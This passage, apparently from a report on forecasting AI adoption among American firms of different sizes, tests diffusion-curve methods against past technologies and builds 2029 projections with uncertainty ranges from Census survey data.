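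The forecasts for natural gas and hydropower failed for a different reason. Each source's share of energy use hardly changed over the 30 years tested, but total demand kept growing, so output rose above the fixed ceiling in the forecasts. Forecasting the share avoided this problem. For the same reason, forecasting an AI adoption rate directly is better than predicting the number of users and dividing by the total.

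### Borrowing the curve of an earlier product

The tests so far assume that the new technology has a record of its own. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, tested forecasts that relied entirely on earlier products, using American sales of consumer electronics. The 23 earlier products, such as video recorders and cordless phones, went on sale before 1995, and the 21 products to be forecast, such as digital cameras and smartphones, came later. For each later product, they took the Bass coefficients p and q from one or more earlier products and used them to forecast yearly sales, 210 figures in all.

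They measured each error as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales.

| Source of the curve | Average error (%) |
|---|---|
| Bass curve fitted to the product's own later sales | 13.7 |
| Best single earlier product, chosen with hindsight | 30.1 |
| Average of all 23 earlier products | 53.3 |
| Average of the five most similar products | 53.4 |
| The most similar single product | 64.9 |
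| A single product chosen at random | 69.3 |
| Published averages for consumer electronics, two sources | 69.0 and 103.1 |

Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than forecasts based on one picked at random, although the researchers had compared products on thirteen characteristics, including price, portability and usefulness to small businesses. Averaging several products helped, but there was little to gain beyond five or six. For AI, an average of several past cases is likely to do at least as well as the one that seems most similar, whether that is electricity or the internet.

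The later products also spread faster. Goodwin and colleagues found that q was about 0.49 higher for products launched after 1995, even after allowing for the number of observations. Curves from older products therefore tended to be too slow, and forecasters could not have seen this from data up to 1995. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and mention other research that attributes the faster spread to rapidly falling prices.

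Goodwin and colleagues took each product's final market from its own later sales, which a forecaster at launch could not have known, so real forecasts would have done worse in this respect. But yearly sales include replacements and second purchases and are harder to predict than the share of users, so a 50% error in yearly sales does not mean a 50% error in an adoption rate. For a firm survey, the study is a better guide to how the methods rank than to how large the error would be.

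Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch took longer to reach peak sales. Including that gap in a Bayesian model significantly improved forecasts made early in a product's life.

### Asking firms what they expect

A forecaster can also use firms' own plans instead of a diffusion curve. Comparing BTOS answers about the next six months with actual use six months later shows how accurate those plans were, without requiring a model.

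Firms' plans to use AI were most clearly successful in predicting the acceleration in use in early 2025. Goldschlag reports that the share of firms expecting to use AI started to climb faster in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. A curve fitted that autumn would have missed the change because it could only continue the growth already in its data. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI, and actual use was in line with this by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026).

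The record over a longer period is more mixed. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' planned and actual AI use in the BTOS from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and most recently close to what they expected. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025 more than 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026.

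In September 2023, 3.7% of firms used AI. Firms expected that share to reach at least 4.6%, but it reached about 4.2%. This early miss was small in percentage points, but firms had expected nearly twice the growth that occurred, so a forecaster who carried their optimism forward for several years would have been badly wrong.

On average, firms predicted their AI use to within two percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. This does not show that their plans were better than a forecast of no change, which would have been off by about as much. Under the old BTOS question, use rose from 4.6% to 10% in about 20 months, or roughly 1.6 points every six months. The case for using firms' plans rests more on how well they predicted the change in trend in 2025, and on the recent figures.

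In the Census Bureau's surveys up to May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. According to Kent Applied's table, actual use was about 21% in June and 24.2% in mid-October. Firms' expectations were therefore about one percentage point too low, while a no-change forecast would have been three or four points too low over the same period. The October figure is based on the survey's new wording, which may have changed it slightly.

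Accuracy varied greatly between industries. In November 2025, firms in professional services and in finance expected AI use to rise by about three points in six months, and in both sectors it rose by more. Some of the variation is noise, because each sector's standard error is between one and three points. Highfill and Samuels think the overall improvement could mean that businesses are learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but say they need a longer series to be sure.

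A forecaster can run the same check for each size class, since the BTOS asks firms of every size both questions. Comparing plans with use 24 weeks later, instead of 26, is best because both answers then come from the same panel, as long as the bureau has not replaced its sample in between. If small firms overstate their plans more than large ones, the forecaster can correct for this before using the plans in a forecast.

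### What the tests cover

Most of the evidence comes from consumer goods, energy and farming, and nearly all of it consists of national totals. A household buying a video recorder makes a simpler decision than a business that has to fit a tool into its work. The horsepower and cloud series are closer to the business case, but neither shows adoption among the smallest firms.

The samples also favor technologies that succeeded. Wagenvoort began with 1,362 data series and kept 120, each of which had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling, and removed any period of decline at the end. Goodwin and colleagues began with 97 products and dropped earlier ones for which they could not fit a sensible Bass curve. Both choices were necessary because a forecast cannot be scored until the outcome is known, but they make S-curves look more reliable than they are. Wagenvoort acknowledges the bias and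 found similar results when he filtered less strictly and kept 154 technologies.

Technologies that stall early rarely enter such collections. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in 1932 as an easier alternative to the standard layout, never spread widely, as Langrené and colleagues recount. The factory surveys of 1988 and 1993 included several advanced technologies whose use stagnated or fell. A forecaster looking at the early curve of any of these technologies could not have known that it would depart from the usual path. This matters less for AI in general, now that about a quarter of American firms use it, than for particular uses of AI that only a few small firms have tried.

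Hindcasts by firm size are even rarer. Even the simplest one needs adoption rates for the same size classes at three dates, measured with the same survey question, so that two can be used to fit a line and the third to test it. The American surveys of computer use in small firms and of internet access by plant size each provide rates for only one date.

The available tests suggest that forecasts will be less accurate for smaller firms. Errors shrink as adoption approaches its ceiling, and AI adoption is 22% among firms with 10 to 19 employees, compared with 41% among those with 250 or more. The smaller firms are therefore at an earlier stage, unless their ceiling is much lower.

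Eurostat's figures on paid cloud services are probably the best data for a proper test. They cover the same three size classes in repeated surveys, and firms buy cloud services by subscription, as they do AI. A forecaster could fit a curve to each class using the surveys up to 2020 or so, forecast 2025, and check whether the forecasts are too high or too low and whether they miss by more for firms with 10 to 49 employees than for firms with 250 or more.

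## Judging where AI differs from the past cases

A past case is a good guide to AI only to the extent that AI spreads for the same reasons. Small firms can start using AI on computers they already own, so it is spreading about three times as fast as paid cloud services did. But more than a third of American firms seem to think AI has no place in their business, so adoption may level off well below 100%. That limit can rise as the products improve. Some firms also stop using AI, and new firms may use it from their first day.

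### Little to buy before starting

A workshop owner who wanted electric power in 1910 needed motors, wiring and a nearby power line. Using a chatbot requires a computer and an internet connection, which most small businesses had by 2001. Suppliers charge for AI by the month or add it to software that firms already use.

This applies more to some kinds of AI than to others. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative AI, which firms can get through cheap public tools, from what it calls core AI, such as machine learning and machine vision, which usually takes deliberate investment in data systems, expertise and reorganization. The study linked 2023 and 2024 surveys of Danish firms with at least five employees to government registers. By 2024, about half of the surveyed firms used generative AI. The true share may be lower because large firms were more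 likely to respond. The average respondent had 90 employees, compared with 36 for all Danish firms of this kind.

The best American evidence on how firms start using AI comes from the AI supplement that the Census Bureau added to the BTOS between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, for a response rate of about 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the supplement to estimate that 18% of firms use AI and that these firms account for 32% of employment. Among firms using AI, 57% had it in three or fewer functions. Tabarrok adds that 64% of adopters made no changes to the business to use AI. About 15% trained existing staff, another 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills.

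Most firms in the BTOS therefore adopted AI much as small businesses once adopted e-mail. Factory electrification and computer-aided design spread too slowly to be used for forecasting how many small firms will report using AI.

European surveys allow a closer comparison, because Eurostat measures the use of both AI and paid cloud services among firms with 10 or more employees. Pulito and colleagues cite Eurostat's AI figures. The British AI figures, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), appear in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). The diffusion speeds are calculated with a ceiling of 100% of firms.

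| Technology and place | Firms covered | Period | Adoption rate (%) | Speed (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, European Union | 10 or more employees | 2023–2025 | 8 to 20 | 0.53 |
| AI, United Kingdom | 10 or more employees | 2023–2026 | 12 to 35 | 0.46 |
| AI, United States (BTOS) | All employers | November 2025–October 2026 | 17.3 to 24.6 | 0.50 |
| Paid cloud services, European Union | 10 or more employees | 2014–2025 | 17.8 to 52.7 | 0.15 |

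Three separate surveys put the speed of AI's spread at about 0.5 a year. Eurostat added a technology to its AI list in 2025, which may have raised the European figure a little. The cloud series starts at about the level AI has now reached, so a difference in stage doesn't explain why cloud services spread so much more slowly. Cloud services were also sold by subscription, so low monthly payments alone don't make a technology spread fast. Moving files and accounts to a new system takes more work than trying a chatbot.

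### Size, skills and earlier technology

Evidence from before generative AI looks less favorable to small firms. Calvino and colleagues used official surveys of firms in 15 countries from 2017 to 2023, when between 4% and 10% of firms used AI. Large firms were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use it than otherwise similar small firms, and the gap ranged from 5 to 37 points between countries.

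A 20-point gap is very large when so few firms use a technology. If 6% of small firms and 26% of large ones used AI, for example, the gap in log-odds would be 1.7. In the latest BTOS figures, the gap between firms with 10 to 19 employees and those with 250 or more is also about 19 points, but only 0.9 in log-odds because more firms of all sizes use AI. The comparison is rough because the surveys differ in their questions and countries, but it suggests that generative AI has made it easier for small firms to start using AI, and that a forecaster who took the size gap from the older data would overestimate how long small firms will lag.

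The older data are a better guide to the kinds of AI that need preparation. Calvino and colleagues found that firms with more digital technology and infrastructure were more likely to use AI in all nine countries they could test. Computing skills were linked to AI use in five of six countries, and training in two of five. A one-percentage-point higher share of university-educated workers was associated with a 0.53-point higher chance of using AI in Denmark and a 0.15-point higher chance in Portugal. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) found a similar pattern in 2018 data, where firms that used AI relied more on cloud computing and digital information.

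If a kind of AI works only for firms with cloud services, the cloud curve limits how far it can spread. In 2025, 49.3% of European firms with 10 to 49 employees paid for cloud services, so at most about half could use such AI. At the speed of 0.15 a year, that limit would rise to about 67% in 2030. A curve fitted to small firms' use of machine learning on their own sales data should therefore not rise above the cloud curve.

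Skills are a smaller obstacle to generative AI than to core AI. Pulito and colleagues found that firms with more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely to use core AI, while those with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. Many small firms without an engineer employ someone with a degree in business or languages. Among Danish firms, size and digital maturity predicted both whether a firm used AI and how broadly, while education mainly predicted whether it used AI at all.

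### Firms that see no use for AI

The supplement also shows why some firms don't plan to use AI. Nationally, 21.6% of firms planned to use AI in the next six months, 56.2% did not and 22.2% were unsure, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Firms with no plans could choose more than one reason. The table gives the answers from North Carolina, where results on AI use and plans were within about a percentage point of the national ones. The last column converts each answer to a share of all the state's firms by multiplying it by 56.4%, the share with no plans.

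| Reason | Firms with no plans to use AI (%) | All firms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63 | 36 |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22 | 12 |
| Privacy or security concerns | 22 | 12 |
| Cost | 7 | 4 |
| Lack of skilled workers | 6 | 3 |

If the 36% of firms that see no application never adopt AI, the ceiling on adoption is 64%. A logistic curve with that ceiling, drawn through the same two BTOS readings, reaches 59% in October 2031, compared with 80% when the ceiling is 100%. The unsure firms did not have to give a reason. If the same share of them, 63%, also see no use for AI, the ceiling drops to about 50%.

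These figures describe small firms almost exactly, since firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of the total. Even if no larger firm had answered that AI was not applicable, the share of small firms giving that answer would be only 37%. Large firms probably give it less often, because they have more departments in which AI might be useful. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already use AI, so the adoption ceiling for those firms must be at least that high.

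Cost, which drives adoption in the threshold model, was a much less common reason. Only about 4% of firms have no plans for AI and give cost as a reason, so even free AI would bring in few of them quickly. More useful products or a neighbor's good example would matter more. A forecast for small firms based mainly on the falling price of AI would probably be too high.

British surveys point the same way but differ on whether cost is a main barrier. The first, commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in early 2025, found that 16% of businesses used AI, 5% planned to and 80% did neither. Technopolis Group, one of the two firms that carried out the research, reports that the main barriers were the lack of an identified need and limited skills. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* (2026) reports that a 2026 survey of 1,320 British micro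 and small businesses found that cost, skills and trust were holding them back. Cost may matter mainly to firms that already want to use AI more, since owners who see no use for it have no reason to look at its price.

The government repeated its survey in 2026 to see whether the barriers to adoption had changed. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the same topics, using 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April, followed by 50 longer ones. Repeated questions are the most useful evidence on a ceiling on adoption because they show whether the share of firms that see no need for AI is shrinking.

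A single survey can badly mislead forecasters about the ceiling on adoption. Anyone who assumed that the 80% of firms in early 2025 would never use AI would have put the British ceiling at about 20%. In 2026 the ONS measured AI use at 35% among firms with 10 or more employees. That is far above 20%, although AI is more common in this group than among the smallest firms.

"Not applicable" may also not always be a considered judgment. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American workers about the tasks for which they use generative AI. It found users in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers had adopted it, so people doing very similar work differ a great deal in whether they use it. If half the bookkeepers in a town use AI, the other half could probably find a use for it too. The contagion model describes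 this situation, which means the 64% ceiling is more likely to be too low than too high for office-based small firms. This applies less to a roofing business with no office staff.

Privacy and legal concerns are likely to delay adoption at small firms more than at large ones. A large company can pay a lawyer once to review a supplier's contract for thousands of employees. A dental practice pays the same amount to cover eight. About 12% of all firms have no plans for AI and cite privacy or security as a reason. Settling these concerns could noticeably raise the adoption ceiling, though many of those firms also gave other reasons.

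### A ceiling that moves

Hybrid corn gave farmers much the same improvement each year, though breeders developed new varieties for more regions. AI products have changed far more within three years. A forecaster who fits a curve with a fixed ceiling assumes that the same firms will have a use for AI in 2031 as today.

Suppose that 22% of firms in a size class use AI, the speed is 0.6 a year and the ceiling is 50%. The adoption rate is 29.4% after one year and 47% after five. If the ceiling instead rises by five points a year because the products keep improving, the rate is 29.8% after one year and 61% after five. A rising ceiling therefore always makes the fixed-ceiling forecast too low, but the error is too small for a survey to detect in the first year or two and then grows quickly, reaching 14 points by year five.

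Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a model in which this happens. Each technology i has a level y, which can stand for its performance, output or demand, and a ceiling u:

dyᵢ/dt = r yᵢ(1 − yᵢ/uᵢ)

The first equation is the ordinary logistic equation with growth rate r. In the second, the ceiling uᵢ rises at rate σ when related technologies are ahead of technology i, and otherwise stays where it is. The simulation had ten technologies, each linked to about five neighbors. A technology may level off and then start growing again when its neighbors improve. For AI in small firms, the neighbors might be accounting packages, online shops and phone systems. A supplier that adds AI to its booking software could give a hairdresser a use for AI that did not exist the year before.

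Roman and Bertolotti then added supply, demand and investment. Investment rises when demand meets supply, then falls as new supply uses up demand. When investment is too high, this produces cycles. When they combined the cycles with the network, high investment or strong links between technologies produced irregular booms and busts that are very hard to predict. They argue that AI could go through such a bust, a new "AI winter" like the earlier collapses in AI research funding.

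If they are right, a smooth S-curve is the wrong shape, and a forecaster who fits one during a boom will overestimate adoption. The evidence that this applies to firms is thin. Roman and Bertolotti matched the boom-and-bust pattern to 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles that many people bought hoping to resell at a profit. A small firm that pays for AI to write its invoices has no such motive. Business use of the internet kept growing after internet shares crashed in 2000, so a fall in investment need not cause a fall in adoption. Less investment could still hurt small firms if AI suppliers raised prices or closed, and it could slow the improvements that raise the ceiling on adoption.

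### Firms that stop and firms that start with AI

If a share δ of users stops each year, as in the extended Bass model, the logistic equation becomes

dF/dt = bF(1 − F/K) − δF

which a little algebra turns into

dF/dt = (b − δ)F(1 − F/[K(1 − δ/b)])

If a constant share δ of users stops each year, adoption still follows a logistic curve, but its speed is b − δ instead of b and its ceiling is K(1 − δ/b) instead of K. For example, if the true speed is 0.6, the true ceiling is 100% and 10% of users stop each year, the survey shows a speed of 0.5 and adoption levels off at 83%. The forecast is too high only if the forecaster assumes a ceiling of 100%, or if the share of users who stop each year rises over time.

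Small firms are more likely to stop using AI by chance. If each team that uses AI has a 20% chance of giving it up in a given year, and teams decide independently, a firm with one such team has a 20% chance of becoming a non-user, while a firm with three has a 0.8% chance (0.2³). In a business of six people, AI use may end when the one person who liked it leaves. Abandonment therefore probably lowers the adoption ceiling more in the smallest size classes than in the largest.

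The BTOS could measure this, because it surveys the same firms repeatedly, but the published tables give only the net result. Firms that buy AI do seem to use it, at least if they are large. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked accounts of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations, to financial data on American public companies. Of the 417 companies with an account, 410 had sent messages.

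New firms, by contrast, raise the adoption rate. *A.I. Adoption in America* found that younger firms were more likely to use AI than older ones of the same size and industry, and Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger firms in four countries. Suppose 22% of the firms in a size class use AI, and each year 10% of the firms close and are replaced by new ones, 40% of which use AI. Even if no existing firm starts or stops using AI, the rate would rise by 0.10 × (40 − 22) = 1.8 points in the first year and by about seven points over five years. Few very large firms are new, so almost all of this effect falls on small firms. New cotton mills raised the electrified share in the same way, but a new business today can start using AI within an hour of opening.

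Adoption may also change which size class a firm is in. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used monthly records of every wage payment to follow Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025 these firms had 11% fewer employees than their earlier growth implied, relative to non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which hired less rather than laying people off.

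A firm that would have grown to 21 employees without AI might thus have 19. It stays in the class of 10 to 19 instead of moving to the class of 20 to 49, and so raises the adoption rate in the smaller class. Internet banking had the opposite effect on banks. If the Danish result holds elsewhere, the adoption rate among small firms will rise slightly faster than it would from decisions to adopt alone. Bonin and colleagues compare each firm with its own earlier path, so part of the gap could come from firms that adopted AI at the end of a growth spurt and would have slowed anyway.

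### Does AI follow earlier technologies?

The best-known argument that AI will spread as gradually as past technologies comes from the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, as it did when factories had to reorganize around electric motors, because it depends on how fast people, organizations and laws change. They give little weight to headline adoption figures because, although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, this accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

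Later data on depth of use support them. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Only 6% of the British small firms in the 2026 survey had embedded AI in daily work across the business. The 15% of American adopters that built new workflows make up under 3% of all firms. About 10% of adopters said AI had done tasks an employee used to do, and 7.1% of those said it had taken over a large number of them, which comes to about one American firm in 800.

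The opposing view is that agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, will remove the slow part. Co-invention held back deeper use of the internet, and an agent that can link a shop's website to its stock records does some of that work itself. Small firms would gain the most, because they rarely employ anyone who could have done it. In the threshold model, agents would lower the fixed cost of reorganizing, which would lower the critical size. Forecasts based on past curves for enterprise software and computer-aided design would then be much too slow.

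Some evidence already points to faster growth in AI use within firms that have adopted it. Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organizations that had adopted it by the start of that period. At its recent pace, the share of American firms using AI grows by only about a third in nine months. A survey that asks only whether firms use AI would miss most of this growth.

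The study, however, provides little evidence about small firms. It covers one product, and its finding that adopters are larger and spend more on research comes only from public companies. It counts a company as a non-adopter even if the company uses a competing AI product. A forecaster who used this study to estimate the adoption gap between large and small firms would probably overstate it, because small firms are more likely to use cheaper plans or free tools. All the researchers worked for OpenAI as staff or paid contractors. Other uses of ChatGPT produced the overwhelming majority of the text in this period, so the growth did not come from agents.

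The Danish employment records are stronger evidence against the slow view. If small adopters did change their hiring within three years, they changed how they work much faster than owners of steam-powered factories did. There is a hint of the same change in the BTOS. Tabarrok notes that among firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4% in the winter of 2023–24 to 7.1% two years later. That is a speed of about 0.57 a year, as fast as adoption, though from a tiny base.

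The two views disagree much less about the BTOS adoption rate than about how deeply firms will use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that most small firms will soon use a chatbot for something, just as most soon had an internet connection. The main doubt in forecasting that kind of use is the adoption ceiling. Forecasts of how many small firms will reorganize around AI differ severalfold depending on which view is used, and nobody has yet measured agents' effect on small firms.

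The next AI supplement could narrow the range. Just under 3% of firms had built new workflows for AI in the winter of 2025–26. If that share grows at a rate of 0.17 a year, as computer-aided design did in factories, it will be about 4% two years later. If it grows at 0.5, as AI adoption has, it will be about 7%. With more than 100,000 responses, the Census Bureau could easily tell the two apart.

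## Building a forecast for each firm size, with ranges

About half of American firms with 5 to 9 employees will probably use AI in some business function by the autumn of 2029, up from 21% in 2026. A reasonable range is 29% to 68%. Almost all of that width comes from uncertainty about how fast AI will keep spreading and how many small firms will ever use it, and errors in today's survey figures add very little.

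### How far small firms trail large ones

The calculation uses Willison's six-survey averages to 4 October 2026, computed from the Census Bureau's file on employment size. AI use was 21.1% among firms with 5 to 9 employees and 40.7% among firms with 250 or more, or −1.32 and −0.38 in log-odds. At a speed of 0.50 a year, the log-odds gap of 0.94 puts the small firms about 1.9 years behind.

This figure assumes that both classes move at the same speed, but the large firms have recently moved somewhat faster. About 30% of them used AI in February 2026 under the current question, so their log-odds have risen at roughly 0.7 a year since then, compared with about 0.5 for all firms. At 0.7 a year, the large firms passed 21% 1.3 years ago, and at 0.5 a year, the small firms need 1.9 years to reach 41%. Either lag is short by past standards, closer to that for internet access than to the eight to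 twelve years for cloud services.

The table applies the calculation to every size class and projects each one three years ahead. The forecasts are for the average of the six surveys from late July to the end of September 2029, the same part of the year as the starting figures. If the bureau keeps to its yearly schedule, the starting and 2029 averages will both come from the first round of a new sample, when it contacts some firms by letter as well as by email.

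| Employees | 2026 (%) | Years behind the largest firms | 2029, same speed (%) | 2029, half the speed (%) | 2029, same speed with a 50% ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3 | 1.6 | 58 | 39 | 40 |
| 5–9 | 21.1 | 1.9 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| 10–19 | 22.1 | 1.8 | 56 | 38 | 39 |
| 20–49 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| 50–99 | 27.9 | 1.1 | 63 | 45 | – |
| 100–249 | 33.5 | 0.6 | 69 | 52 | – |
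| 250 or more | 40.7 | 0 | 75 | 59 | – |

For firms with 5 to 9 employees, three years of growth at 0.50 a year raises the log-odds by 1.50 to 0.18, or 55% of firms. At half that speed, the log-odds rise by 0.75, which gives 36%. With a 50% ceiling, the starting value becomes ln[21.1/(50 − 21.1)] = −0.31. Adding 1.50 gives 1.19, which converts to 77% of the ceiling, or 38% of firms. The last column stops at 50 employees because a 50% ceiling is hard to believe for larger firms, since some groups of them have already passed it.

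The Census Bureau updates the file every two weeks, so anyone can repeat these steps with newer rates. The first six-survey average that uses only the "Super Intelligence" wording should be available in mid-January 2027.

### What supports each assumption

Business surveys in the United States, Britain and the European Union have all shown AI spreading at about 0.5 a year, which supports using the same speed. The national rate is also a good guide to small firms, since they are 95% of all firms.

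The half-speed case is based on how much the speed has varied. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old BTOS series and found that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. At the adoption rates of the time, those slopes are speeds of roughly 0.3 and 0.6, so half the present speed is close to the speed in the first year of the series. Poleg chose the breakpoint by searching the data and calls it exploratory. It also falls two weeks after the U.S. Census Bureau began collecting from a new sample, which might have shifted the level but is very unlikely to have caused a year of faster growth. The Census Bureau also found no significant change in use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, which would fit a slower spread among the smallest firms, although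 their use rose over the summer.

The 50% ceiling leaves out firms that see no use for AI and assumes that undecided firms would split in the same proportion as those with a view. The main evidence against it is a four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which 69% of firms already use AI. That survey covers more large firms and asks the question differently, so it does not settle how many of the smallest American firms will adopt AI.

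The 38% in the last column is probably too low even if the ceiling is right. The speed of 0.50 comes from a curve with a ceiling of 100%. A curve drawn through the same national readings with a ceiling of 50% has a speed of 0.69 and gives 43% in 2029. Keeping 0.50 with the lower ceiling implies that growth slows sharply at once.

### From scenarios to a range

The three scenarios have no probabilities attached, and none combines slow spread with a low ceiling, so they don't give a range. A forecaster can build one in three steps, accounting first for sampling error, then for uncertainty about speed and ceiling, and then for the accuracy of past forecasts.

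Sampling error is the smallest source of uncertainty in the forecast. The bureau publishes a standard error with each estimate, which it calculates by leaving out a tenth of the sample at a time and measuring how much the result changes. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If firms with 5 to 9 employees supply 3,000 of the roughly 20,000 answers in each survey, their 90% margin over six surveys is about half a percentage point before weighting, and it grows to less than one point over three years. For firms with 250 or more employees, the margin is about 1.6 points.

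Estimates for narrower groups are noisier, and the bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate. With a standard error of 2.1 points, it would withhold a rate of 4% but publish one of 20%. An average of the published cells for small firms by industry can therefore be too high, because it can leave out the industries that use AI least.

Speed and ceiling need to vary together, since early data fix only the present growth. A convenient way to do this is to choose the growth first, as a proportion of the current adoption rate, and then find the speed that matches it under each ceiling:

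b = g/(1 − F/K)

Here g is proportional growth, which has averaged about 40% a year nationally. The table gives the 2029 rate for firms with 5 to 9 employees when growth starts at 0.5, 1, or 1.5 times that pace.

| Growth at the start (per year) | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 75% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| 40% | 43 | 51 | 55 |
| 60% | 47 | 62 | 72 |

The forecaster then assigns probabilities, here 50% to the middle row and middle column and 25% to each outer row and column, so the central cell has a probability of 25% and each corner 6.25%. These weights are a judgment, and someone who puts more trust in the firms that see no use for AI would move weight to the left. Sorting the nine results from lowest to highest and adding up their probabilities gives a median of 51% and an 80% range from 36% to 62%. A computer can use thousands of random draws instead of nine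 cases, which makes the range smoother but no better supported by evidence.

Over three years, the growth rate affects the forecast about twice as much as the ceiling does. Varying the growth rate changes the forecast by up to 26 points with a 75% ceiling, while varying the ceiling changes it by up to 12 points with 40% growth. After ten years at 40% growth, the forecast depends almost entirely on the ceiling, ranging from 50% with the lowest ceiling to 98% with the highest.

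The last step corrects for overconfidence. A forecaster runs the same procedure on past technologies and counts how often the 80% range contained the outcome. If it did so only 60% of the time, the range should be about 1.5 times as wide, because the middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations from the center and the middle 60% extends 0.84. Stretching the range by that factor in log-odds on each side of the median turns a range of 36% to 62% into one of 29% to 68%.

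Wagenvoort also widened the computed ranges by an amount that depended on how far a technology had spread, and calibrated the widening on hindcasts. The resulting ranges can be very wide, as in the forecast for the world's useful solar energy in 2050, which has a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90% range from 13 to 470. An adoption rate cannot exceed 100%, so its range can never be that wide, but a good fit to one year of data would still not be enough to justify a narrow range for 2029.

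### When to fit the size classes together

Fitting each size class separately captures real differences in speed but also mistakes noise for them. Pooling the classes reduces that noise but can hide real differences. The four classes below 50 employees report similar rates, so they can share one speed. Their starting levels should stay separate because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes the pattern by size as J-shaped, and a model in which use always rises with size would get the smallest firms wrong.

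Firms with 250 or more employees have a measured speed of about 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.08 because each six-survey average contains only about 2,600 of their responses. The estimate is far enough above 0.5 to suggest a real difference, but too imprecise to measure that difference well.

A hierarchical model offers a compromise. It assumes that the speeds of the classes are scattered around a common average, and it pulls each measured speed towards that average, by more when the measurement is noisier. If B is the average speed, τ (tau) the typical spread between classes and s the standard error of the speed measured in one class, the estimate for that class is

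w × (measured speed) + (1 − w) × B, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

With B = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the largest firms have w = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0064) = 0.61 and an estimated speed of 0.62. Their forecast for 2029 rises from 75% to a little over 80%. For a small cell, such as builders with 5 to 9 employees, the standard error might be 0.4. Then w is only 0.06, so a measured speed of 0.9 becomes an estimate of 0.52. The estimate gives little weight to the cell's own data, which is right when there is so little of it.

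Seven classes are too few to estimate τ well, so the forecaster has to check how much the forecast changes when τ is 0.05 or 0.2. Ceilings are even harder to estimate because no class has come close enough to levelling off, so the model would return whatever ceiling the forecaster assumed.

### Converting to an employment-weighted rate

To get an employment-weighted forecast, a forecaster multiplies each size class's rate by its share of employment and adds the results. In Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees account for 56.2% of employment. The table uses 23% as the current rate for all firms with fewer than 50 employees.

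| Scenario | Firm-weighted (%) | Employment-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 | 34 |
| 2029, same speed everywhere | 58 | 69 |
| 2029, half the speed everywhere | 39 | 52 |
| 2029, same speed, with a 50% ceiling below 50 employees | 41 | 64 |

A low ceiling for small firms lowers the firm-weighted forecast by 17 points but the employment-weighted one by only five. Whether small restaurants and builders ever use AI therefore matters much less for forecasting productivity than for planning a programme to support them.

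The employment-weighted forecasts are probably too low. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports an employment-weighted rate of 32% for the winter of 2025–26, when only about 30% of even the largest firms used AI. A weighted average of the class rates could not exceed 30%, so the biggest employers within the top class must use AI more than the rest of it. Projecting the class rates back to that winter and weighting them by employment gives about 26%, which is 0.3 too low in log-odds. Adding 0.3 to the log-odds of the forecasts raises the 69% to 75% and the 52% to 59%.

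### Writing the forecast down and scoring it

Besides the definition of use, the date and the size class, a forecaster should record when the data end and how to calculate the rate. In the worked example, the data end on 4 October 2026. The rate is the share of firms that report using AI, out of all firms that answer the question, including those that answer "do not know". It is averaged over the six surveys from late July to the end of September 2029.

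The Census researchers' forecast of 22% adoption was too high or too low depending on its date. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption at 22% within six months of a survey period that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The researchers' poster on the same data puts it at about 22% by the fall of 2026. Kent Applied's readings for the six surveys that came six months later average 21.1%, about a point below the first forecast. The average to 4 October was 23.3%, more than a point above the second.

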